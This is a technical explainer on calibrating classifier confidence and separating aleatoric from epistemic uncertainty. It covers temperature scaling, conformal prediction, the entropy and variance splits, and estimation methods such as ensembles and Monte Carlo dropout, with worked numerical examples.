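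The usual training loss, the log loss, is proper, but a proper loss favours the true probabilities only on average over new data. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence in those labels. Guo and colleagues observed this in the ResNet, whose log loss on test images got worse late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with weaker penalties on large weights, but did not claim to have shown that these factors caused it.

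Model size can't fully explain overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than a neural network, is inherently overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

Temperature scaling, the correction that worked best for Guo and colleagues, divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. Developers choose T by minimising the log loss on a held-out set of labelled examples, without changing the network's weights. Adjusting this one number cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers fitted the held-out set too closely and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

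Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, at the best temperature T, the average log loss on the held-out set equals the average entropy of the predictions. The average loss is then what the model's own probabilities imply it should be. If the classifier gets every held-out example right, no best temperature exists, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and every confidence approaches 1. This is a real risk when the held-out set is small.

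Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because the logits stay in the same order, as they did when the cat photo's logits were halved and doubled. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that the entropy of each prediction rises with the temperature.

It would be easy to conclude that temperature scaling also leaves inputs in the same order of confidence. With two classes it does, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more, it may not:

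| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −20) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The top class in the first row has one serious rival, 1 point behind. In the second row it has two, each 1.5 points behind. The number of rivals matters more at high temperatures, and the distance to the closest one matters more at low temperatures. The first row is therefore the more confident above a temperature of about 0.72, and the second row is below it. A system that sends its least confident answer to a person would send a different answer after this correction, even though the predicted classes stay the same.

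Text adds another complication because developers apply the temperature to each fragment separately. Mattei and Loureiro built a toy model of two-fragment texts in which raising the temperature can lower the entropy of the whole text. There are two possible first fragments. The slightly more probable one leaves two options for the second fragment at nearly equal odds, while the other makes the second fragment almost certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the less probable first fragment more common, which lowers the total entropy from 1.08 to 1.05 nats. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often this happens in real language models.

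### Newer networks

Later neural networks are not always as overconfident as those of 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that newer image classifiers, such as Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were more accurate and better calibrated.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three more recent classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, reversing their order.

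Blurring or otherwise corrupting the images lowered the accuracy of all the networks. Calibration got worse in the older networks, as expected, but improved in the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the newer networks' underconfidence. Because the improvement comes from two errors offsetting each other, it would be risky to count on it. Correcting the underconfidence can also backfire for this reason. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised EVA's confidence, and on the most severely corrupted images this left its ECE 0.034 higher than with no correction.

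*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also finds that classifiers adapted from large pretrained networks are better calibrated on shifted data, but that corrections still help them significantly. The choice of correction may explain why this result differs from that of Hekler and colleagues. The paper's recommended corrections include temperature scaling fitted with some out-of-distribution images, whereas Hekler and colleagues used only ordinary ImageNet images.

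Training seems to matter at least as much as architecture. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to four kinds of medical image, higher error again went with worse calibration, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. Convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers on all four kinds. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) retrained a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. The best temperature was about 2 for both, so both were overconfident.

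A single network can be underconfident on some classes and overconfident on others. CLIP matches images with written descriptions, and developers can adapt it to a task by tuning a short learned prompt. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that this tuning makes CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. *M-PFT* (2026) reports the same underconfidence on tuned classes in SigLIP, a similar network. No single temperature can fix both errors, because the tuned classes need a value below 1 and the new classes need a value above 1.

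Developers of the most widely used language models publish little evidence on whether their models' confidence matches how often they are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### One correct label or a split among people

All these measurements assume that each input has one correct label. But people often disagree about whether a comment is hateful, or whether one sentence implies another. If 70 of 100 annotators call a comment hateful, should a good classifier give "hateful" a probability of 0.7, or close to 1 because it is the majority label?

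*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers use the same probabilities for two incompatible purposes. Some treat them as the chance that the model's answer is right and check this by averaging over many inputs, as ECE does. Others treat them as the share of people who would choose each label, which they have to check separately for each input. An even split between two labels could mean that both are reasonable or that the model's prediction is unreliable, and the probabilities alone don't show which.

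The choice of target can determine whether temperature scaling appears to improve calibration. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with three groups of points. Two groups had clear labels, and in the third, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. Majority voting gave every point in the third group the same label. Temperature scaling fitted to the voted labels reduced the ECE measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE measured against a randomly chosen annotator's label from 6.26% to 9.64%. The scaling had pushed confidence in the third group towards 1, which matched the voted labels but overstated the 70% chance that an annotator would choose the majority label.

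They found the same problem in real data. CIFAR-10H provides about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. After temperature scaling on voted labels, the ResNet's ECE against individual annotators was 4.3%. Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen annotator's label per photo reduced it to about 1.5%, the same as fitting it to all the labels. One label per photo is enough because the log loss is proper, so when the loss is averaged over many photos, random labels lead to the same temperature as all the labels.

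Baan and colleagues recommend using the class probabilities to represent how people's opinions are divided, and a separate tool to estimate the chance of error, such as a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes. This makes sense for hate speech, where the range of opinion is part of what we want to know. It is less convincing for a skin lesion, which Tao and colleagues also treat as ambiguous. Dermatologists may disagree about a photograph, but a biopsy can often settle the diagnosis, and the patient needs to know the chance of cancer, which may differ from the share of doctors who suspect it.

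Even where the split in annotators' labels is the right target, it is hard to measure. Most datasets have only one label per example, some disagreement comes from careless annotators, and an overall split can hide groups that each agree among themselves.

### Fixing the confidence and varying the answer

In conformal prediction, the user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the method returns a set of labels that contains the right one at least that often. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

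The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and some labelled examples, say 99, that the classifier did not train on.

1. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its correct label. A high score means that the correct label looked implausible.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, compute the same score for every possible label, and include each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

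If the threshold is 0.6, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.4. The cat photo's original probabilities were 0.13 for cat and 0.87 for car, so the set contains only "car", which is wrong. Averaging the three networks gives 0.46 for cat and 0.53 for car, so the set contains both.

The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new input's correct label among the other 99 scores. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that it ranks 90 or lower, in which case it does not exceed the threshold and the set includes the correct label. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) notes that, for n examples, coverage lies between the target and the target plus 1/(n + 1), which here means between 90% and 91%. With fewer than nine examples, guaranteeing 90% coverage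 requires including every label.

The argument doesn't require the classifier to be calibrated or accurate, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. It also doesn't assume a particular data distribution or unlimited data, which Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, considers the method's main advantage.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. This condition may fail when a hospital buys a new scanner. The guarantee also covers only the kind of label used for calibration. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on dermatology data in which prediction sets calibrated on majority labels missed individual experts' labels up to 10 percentage points more often than intended.

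Coverage of 90% is an average over inputs. If 90% of a clinic's patients are easy cases whose prediction sets always contain the right diagnosis, and the other 10% are hard cases whose sets never do, the guarantee still holds. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts proofs that 90% coverage for every patient is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions. A compromise is to calibrate separately for groups of inputs, such as age bands. This leaves fewer examples to calibrate each group, a drawback that Dewolf examines.

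### Good ranking with the wrong scale

A score can rank errors in nearly the right order and still be far from their actual size. Singh found this in a world model, a network that predicts how a robot's state will change in response to its actions. Developers can train a robot's controller inside such a model instead of on the real machine. Singh's test model simulates a four-legged robot using an ensemble of five predictors. Its developers use the standard deviation of the five predictions as a penalty to keep the controller away from situations where the model is unreliable.

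Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, this disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, where 1 means that the two are in exactly the same order. Some correlation would be expected because both tend to grow over time, but disagreement also ranked errors better than the number of steps did.

The ensemble's disagreement was far too small compared with its errors. If errors followed a bell curve with the ensemble's standard deviation, 68% would be smaller than one standard deviation. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% were. Even for a single step, the average error was 8.3 times the average disagreement.

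Singh traces part of this to the design. Each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so a mistake in the shared part affects all of them. The software also averages their predictions after every step and feeds the average back to all five, which stops small differences from building up. Letting each predictor continue from its own predictions raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%. Among models that Singh trained, five fully separate networks reached 60% and five with a shared core reached 46%, though on only four test trajectories.

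The factor needed to restore 68% coverage grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps, so the single weight that developers already choose for the penalty cannot correct the error at every forecast length. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought coverage at one standard deviation close to 68%. At two standard deviations, coverage over 100 steps was still 84% rather than 95%, because very large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts.

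These results come from one robot and ten 20-second recordings, which the developers may have used to train the model. With models that Singh trained, the same kind of correction worked less consistently on unseen recordings. Singh did not train a controller, so it is unclear how much the wrong scale would matter in practice. The uncorrected disagreement may be enough for choosing which forecasts to distrust most, but a controller that has to keep a safe distance from an obstacle needs to know how large the error could be.

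## Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from lack of knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge epistemic. If a classifier is uncertain because it has seen too few cats, its uncertainty is epistemic, and more labeled photos can reduce it. If a photo is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more labeled photos won't help. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) also counts measurement errors and inputs that leave out something the outcome depends on as sources of aleatoric uncertainty.

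Many writers describe aleatoric uncertainty as the part that more data can't reduce and epistemic uncertainty as the part that it can. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) warns that this distinction depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. A coin toss looks random to a spectator, but someone who had measured the coin's speed and spin might predict how it lands.

### Splitting the entropy

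Researchers usually separate the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing the members of an ensemble, or other models that fit the training data, to see how much they agree.

Take M equally plausible models. Let pₘ(k) be the probability that model m gives to class k, and let p̄(k) be the average over the models. The entropy of the averaged prediction is −Σ p̄(k) ln p̄(k). Replacing the p̄(k) in front of the logarithm with the average that defines it gives

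H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln p̄(k)

Each term −pₘ(k) ln p̄(k) equals −pₘ(k) ln pₘ(k) + pₘ(k) ln(pₘ(k)/p̄(k)), so the sum splits in two:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln(pₘ(k)/p̄(k))

total entropy = average entropy + mutual information

The inner sum in the last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one model's prediction from the average. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so mutual information is zero only when all the models agree. It is called mutual information because it also measures how much we would learn from the outcome, on average, about which model is right.

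For the three networks given the cat photo, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.75 nats. The entropies of their individual predictions average 0.61 nats, and the difference of 0.14 nats is the mutual information.

Researchers usually interpret average entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Even if we knew which model was right, its prediction would still be uncertain, and average entropy estimates that remaining uncertainty.

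### The same split for variance

When the models predict a number, the variance splits in the same way:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

Suppose one network forecasts 18 °C for tomorrow and another forecasts 22 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The average variance is 1. The two means are each 2 degrees from their average of 20, so their variance is 4. The total variance is 5, most of it from the disagreement between the networks.

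The variance split also works for a single class, by counting the outcome as 1 if the class occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives the class probability p, the outcome has variance p(1 − p) under that model. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses this version for language models. Across models, the average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part and the variance of p is the epistemic part.

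### Confidence and disagreement

Here are four pairs of models for a question with two possible answers. Each pair's confidence is the average probability its two models give the favoured answer, or either answer if the two answers tie.

| Probabilities from the two models | Confidence | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
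| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Two models can both assign an outcome a probability of 0.5, or one can assign it 1 and the other 0. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so confidence and total entropy calculated from that average are also the same. Neither score can distinguish a fair coin from complete disagreement between the models.

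The predictions of 0.95 and 0.75 differ more than the predictions of 0.55, but their average has a much higher confidence, 0.85 compared with 0.55. Higher epistemic uncertainty can therefore occur with higher confidence, even with two classes, where higher total entropy always means lower confidence. A system that declined to answer whenever mutual information was above zero would reject the more confident answer and accept the less confident one.

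### The argument for the split

The mathematics of the split is not in doubt. Its interpretation rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures all of the uncertainty.
2. The average entropy of the models is the part that more data can't remove.
3. Whatever remains is the model's ignorance.

Wimmer and colleagues question all three. Their main example is a coin whose bias (its probability of heads) is unknown. One observer considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible, which is a common way to represent complete ignorance. Another knows that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability.

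| Belief about the coin | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bias equally plausible | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

### Is the entropy of the average the right total?

Both observers have a total entropy of 0.69, because both give heads a probability of 0.5 on average. Wimmer and colleagues find this counter-intuitive, since the second observer has ruled out every bias except 0 and 1. They accept that one could call the observers equally uncertain about the next toss.

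I think the total is all that someone betting on a single toss needs, but it isn't enough for someone betting on two. If the coin is two-headed or two-tailed, the first toss shows what the second will be, so the entropy of the pair is still 0.69. If every bias is equally plausible, the entropy of the pair is 1.33. The total for one toss therefore doesn't measure everything an observer is unsure of about the coin.

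In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) make the measure of total uncertainty depend on the decision, so entropy is right for only some decisions. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, calculated from the model's own predictive distribution. If the action is to report a probability for every class and the loss is the log loss, the best report is the model's own prediction, and its expected loss is the entropy. If the action is to name one number and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. If the action is to name one class and a mistake loses 1 point, the best choice is the most probable class, and its expected loss is 1 minus that class's probability.

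### Does average entropy survive more data?

The observer who considers every bias equally plausible has an average entropy of 0.50. If more data couldn't remove this part, total entropy would never fall below 0.50. Suppose the coin is in fact two-headed, and the observer updates by Bayes' rule after each toss:

| Tosses, all heads | Probability of heads | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
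|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.287 | 0.252 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

The supposedly irreducible part falls towards zero. If the coin were fair, the entropy left after unlimited tosses would be 0.69, which is more than 0.50. Wimmer and colleagues therefore point out that average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the uncertainty due to chance. It is the observer's current estimate of that uncertainty, and the estimate can be poor when the observer knows little about the coin.

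The estimate is right on average if every coin bias is equally common. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove more generally that average entropy is the best estimate, under squared error, of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. The proof assumes that the model updates by exact Bayesian inference and would eventually settle on one setting of its parameters. Even in simple simulations that met these conditions, the estimate could be far off with little data, because the model could not yet predict what future data would look like.

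The same problem occurs in neural networks. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on 1% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 images and rescaled the scores to a maximum of 1.

| Share of training images | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

More data removed over 90% of the average entropy. Someone who took the initial 0.71 for noise in the photographs would have concluded that buying more labels was mostly pointless. Mutual information, which should fall as the networks learn, rose between 1% and 2%.

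### Is the remainder ignorance?

In the coin example, mutual information is only 0.19 for the observer who considers every bias plausible, against 0.69 for the observer who has narrowed the coin down to two-headed or two-tailed. Most of the biases between 0 and 1 give predictions fairly close to the average of 0.5, while the two-headed and two-tailed hypotheses give predictions as far from it as possible. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

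The numbers make sense as a measure of how much we would learn about the coin from the next toss. One toss reveals everything about a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, but only a little about a coin that could have any bias. Active learning has long used mutual information, under the name BALD, to choose which data to collect.

In the experiments they examined, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that total entropy was often a better estimate than mutual information of how far a model's entropy would eventually fall. Yet choosing data by mutual information produced more accurate models. They suggest this is because mutual information approximates how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters, which matters when active learning acquires only a few labels at a time.

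Wimmer and colleagues also test the measures against a list of requirements, or axioms. According to their paper, total entropy breaks one of them in its strict version, and mutual information breaks three:

| Requirement | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest when every bias is equally plausible | meets it | breaks it |
| Rises when the belief spreads out around the same mean | breaks the strict version | breaks it |
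| Stays the same when the belief moves without changing its spread | does not apply | breaks it |

The claim that mutual information violates the spread requirement is mistaken. The example given for it starts with an even split between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 and ends with every bias equally plausible. This changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, so it doesn't test the requirement, which applies only when the mean stays the same. Mutual information rises in the example anyway, from 0.17 to 0.19. When the spread increases and the mean stays the same, total entropy doesn't change. Average entropy falls because the entropy curve for two classes bends downwards everywhere, so mutual information, which is total entropy minus average entropy, must rise.

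The requirements also conflict with each other. A uniform belief treats every bias as equally plausible. Replacing each bias b by a two-headed coin with probability b, and by a two-tailed coin otherwise, turns this belief into an even split between two-headed and two-tailed coins. Each replacement keeps the mean at b, so the change only spreads the belief out. A measure that strictly rises with spread must therefore be higher for the split belief than for the uniform one, so it can't meet the requirement of being greatest for the uniform belief. Mutual information meets the spread requirement and therefore violates the other. This weakens the objection based on the coin, unless one gives up the idea that spreading a belief out makes it more uncertain.

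Grünefeld and colleagues repeat all three alleged violations and say that the variance split avoids them. It avoids the one about moving the belief. The variance between two models is 0.01 whether they give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.75 and 0.95, while mutual information doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. But the variance split breaks the first requirement, as mutual information does, because the variance is 0.08 when every bias is equally plausible and 0.25 when the coin is known to be either two-headed or two-tailed.

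In practice, the split depends on how researchers obtain the set of models. Wimmer and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to 5% of their original resolution and compared an ensemble with a Laplace approximation, which samples weights close to those of one trained network. Both had a high total entropy, 0.77 for the ensemble and 0.85 for the Laplace approximation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mutual information made up less than 1% of the ensemble's total and more than half of the Laplace approximation's. At least one of the two methods must therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how much uncertainty comes from the blurred images.

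### Whether to keep the distinction

Some researchers conclude that the two categories themselves are flawed. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects definitions that contradict each other. For the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models, because only two are left. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, and these could give either answer.

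Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. Suppose the true relationship between input and outcome is curved, but the model can only fit straight lines. Some error will remain however much data the model gets. This error counts as aleatoric if the term covers whatever the best model of a given type can't remove, but not if it covers only randomness in the outcome itself, since a more flexible model could remove the error.

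Kirchhof and colleagues give an example that is harder to settle by choosing a definition, in which a user asks a chatbot an ambiguous question. No amount of training would reveal what the user meant from the words so far, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the uncertainty is also reducible, because the chatbot can ask a follow-up question. *Position* (2025) argues on similar grounds that the distinction does not help develop agents built on language models.

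Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although only epistemic uncertainty is meant to do this. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for rough communication, but they want researchers to state which source of uncertainty they mean and what task the estimate is for.

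Bickford Smith and colleagues object that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have to cover too many quantities: the model's uncertainty, the amount by which data would reduce it, the model's accuracy and the randomness in the data. They propose replacing the split with the expected reduction in uncertainty from a specified set of new data. Calculating this requires a loss, a learning method and a rule for gathering the data. A particular observation can also increase uncertainty. After ten heads in a row, for example, a tail would raise the observer's total entropy from 0.29 to 0.43.

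Sale and colleagues defend the distinction in a 2026 paper whose title calls it "meaningful and indispensable". Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) report in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that Sale and colleagues regard the alleged failures as "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Two of them, Sale and Hüllermeier, also worked on the critique by Wimmer and colleagues. The positions are compatible, because whether a coin is fair remains different from how much an observer knows about it, even if the formula for measuring ignorance is poor or the two estimates correlate.

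This defence works well against the evidence from axioms and correlations, but less well against the chatbot example, where it is hard to decide which facts count as fixed. A defender can reply that the distinction becomes clear once someone specifies the input, the type of model and the data the model could still receive. But Bickford Smith and colleagues ask for something similar, so much of the remaining dispute is about whether the old names are worth keeping. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) keeps them but drops the link with reducibility. It separates ignorance that more samples of the same kind would reduce from ignorance that can be reduced only by gathering data in a different way.

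### Deriving the measures from a loss

Alamri and colleagues argue that researchers needn't design uncertainty measures or defend them with axioms, because the measures follow from the choice of a model and a loss. They imagine drawing an outcome from the model's own prediction and then scoring the true probabilities on that outcome. For any strictly proper loss (one that only the true probabilities minimise), and subject to some technical conditions, the expected score splits into three terms:

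expected score = grounding + disagreement + average entropy

Grounding is the gap between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities. With the log loss, disagreement is mutual information, and the last two terms add up to the total entropy from before. With the squared loss, the last two terms are the two parts of the variance split. For small disagreements, mutual information is roughly the variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄), so the log loss gives more weight to the same difference between models when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. This is why mutual information doubled when the pair of models moved from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.75 and 0.95.

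If the true probability is 0.6, the models at 0.95 and 0.75 give a grounding of 0.15, a disagreement of 0.04 and an average entropy of 0.38. If both models predict 0.95 and the true probability is 0.5, disagreement is zero but grounding is 0.49. Nobody can calculate grounding without knowing the true probabilities, but Alamri and colleagues include it to make explicit what the other two terms leave out.

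When computed with the log loss, the grounding term penalizes needless caution more than overconfidence, whereas the log loss itself does the opposite. A model that is certain of heads has a grounding of 0.69 when the coin is fair. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an infinite grounding when the coin is two-headed, because it gives some probability to tails, which can't happen. Alamri and colleagues present the term as a way to detect predictions of implausible outcomes, similar to a language model's hallucinations, but it would be a poor guide where false certainty is the greater danger.

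They also argue that calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete without naming the resource that would reduce it, such as data, computing time or a more flexible model. They tested this on an artificial two-class problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. A neural network trained on few examples was overconfident. Training on more data made it more uncertain and brought its predictions closer to the true probabilities.

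A logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities justified, no matter how much data it was trained on. Very small neural networks had the same problem even with 20,000 examples, and making them wider removed it. Under the usual interpretation, this extra uncertainty would count as noise, because more data didn't reduce it.

### Which measure works best

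*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) measures total uncertainty by comparing the model that makes the prediction with the true model. Because the true model is unknown, something has to stand in for it. The prediction can come from a single network, the average of several, or one picked at random. The stand-in can be another single network, the average, or each of the networks in turn. Combining these choices gives nine measures, each with an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The standard split compares a network picked at random with the average.

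Comparing each network with every other one instead of with the average makes the epistemic part larger. It rises from 0.04 to 0.09 for the models at 0.95 and 0.75, and becomes infinite for the models at 1 and 0.

They tested the measures on four collections of small images, with ten models from each of three methods: ensembles, the Laplace approximation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. When a single network from an ensemble made the predictions, its average divergence from the other networks was the best measure for detecting errors. When the ensemble's average made the predictions, the best measure was a total uncertainty that compared the networks with each other. With the Laplace approximation and dropout, measures of total uncertainty based on the single network's prediction worked best, whether the single network or the average made the predictions.

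The differences were often small. In one test, Schweighofer and colleagues measured the accuracy of the ensemble's averaged prediction on only the images with the lowest uncertainty. They varied the share of images included from half to all, and averaged the accuracy over that range.

| Score used to choose the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of the nine totals | 90.30% |
| Total entropy | 90.23% |
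| Average entropy | 90.11% |
| Mutual information | 90.07% |
| Random choice | 83.02% |

The measures supposed to capture chance and lack of knowledge were almost equally useful for avoiding errors, which makes sense because both noise and lack of knowledge lead to wrong answers.

The total and aleatoric measures generally did much better than the epistemic measures at detecting unfamiliar images, although the epistemic measures should have had the advantage. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the image collections contain little noise, so a high average entropy is itself a sign that something is unusual. On familiar images with mild corruption, such as blurring, the epistemic measures did much better than the others, but this advantage disappeared as the corruption got worse. When the measures were used to choose which images to label, their performance depended on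 how faithfully they captured mutual information.

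## How uncertainty about the model is estimated

Mutual information and the variance between models both require a set of plausible models. Nobody can list every setting of a network's weights that fits the training data, so each practical method varies something easier to vary, such as the starting weights. The choice of what to vary is why an ensemble and a Laplace approximation split the uncertainty about the same blurred digits so differently. Other methods compute an uncertainty score from a single network instead of a set.

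### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains several networks, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Mutual information or the standard deviation then measures how much the networks disagree.

Comparing networks trained from different random starting weights can reveal a lack of knowledge, because the loss pushes their outputs to be similar only on inputs like the training data. On other inputs, their outputs depend partly on their starting weights, so they tend to differ. For example, one network may assign a probability near 1 that a strange image is a cat, while another assigns a probability near 1 that it is a car. Each prediction has an entropy near zero, so the uncertainty is visible only when the predictions are compared.

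An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the training, memory and computation of a single network. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) that this makes ensembles hard to use on mobile devices.

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between members. Suppose five networks forecast a temperature. Each forecast has an error shared by all five, typically 3 degrees, plus an independent error of its own, typically 1 degree. The standard deviation between the forecasts will be about 1 degree. Averaging M networks reduces the independent part but not the shared part:

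expected squared error of the average = 3² + 1²/M

With five networks, the expected squared error is 9.2, so the typical error is about 3 degrees, three times the error estimated from their disagreement. With 100 networks, the expected squared error is still 9.01.

Shared errors can come from anything the ensemble members have in common. If every wolf in the training data is labeled a dog, all the members will learn that error. If the architecture shrinks each photo until a crack in a weld disappears, they can all miss the crack. If they all start from the same pretrained weights, they can all inherit the same errors from those weights.

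Networks can also agree on a prediction when the outcome is mostly chance. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time, and five networks are trained only to bet on the right side as often as possible. With enough data, all five choose heads, but that bet still loses 49% of the time. If they were trained with the log loss instead, each would give heads a probability of 0.51, and their average entropy of 0.69 nats would show that the toss is almost pure chance. Disagreement is correctly zero in both cases, because the networks have little left to learn about the coin, but this does not justify confidence that the next toss will be heads.

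With little data, the same networks can also agree on the wrong side. In a sample of 100 tosses, tails outnumber heads about 38% of the time. Five networks trained on the same tails-heavy sample will all predict tails, whatever their starting weights. Training each network on its own 100 tosses would expose this, but few developers have that much spare data.

### Dropout, adapters and other small variations

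Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, estimates uncertainty from variation in the outputs of one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input many times and treats the outputs as if they came from different networks.

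Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training, but it does need many runs per prediction and a network that was trained with dropout. Grünefeld and colleagues could not apply the method to the four language models they tested, because those models had been trained without dropout.

The amount of uncertainty also depends on the dropout rate, which is usually a developer's choice. Consider an output that is a weighted sum of features zᵢ with weights wᵢ. If dropout removes each feature with probability r and scales up the rest to keep the average the same, then

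variance of the output = r/(1 − r) × Σ wᵢ²zᵢ²

For fixed weights, raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so more data can reduce the variance only by changing the weights or the features. A developer who keeps r fixed therefore can't be sure that the uncertainty will shrink as the network learns.

Training even two full copies of a large pretrained model may be too expensive. Developers can instead train an ensemble of adapters. An adapter keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction, often the product of two thin matrices. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while a correction using matrices of width 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Five such adapters, trained from different random seeds, need about 2% as much storage as the original matrix. Each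 prediction still requires running the model once with each adapter.

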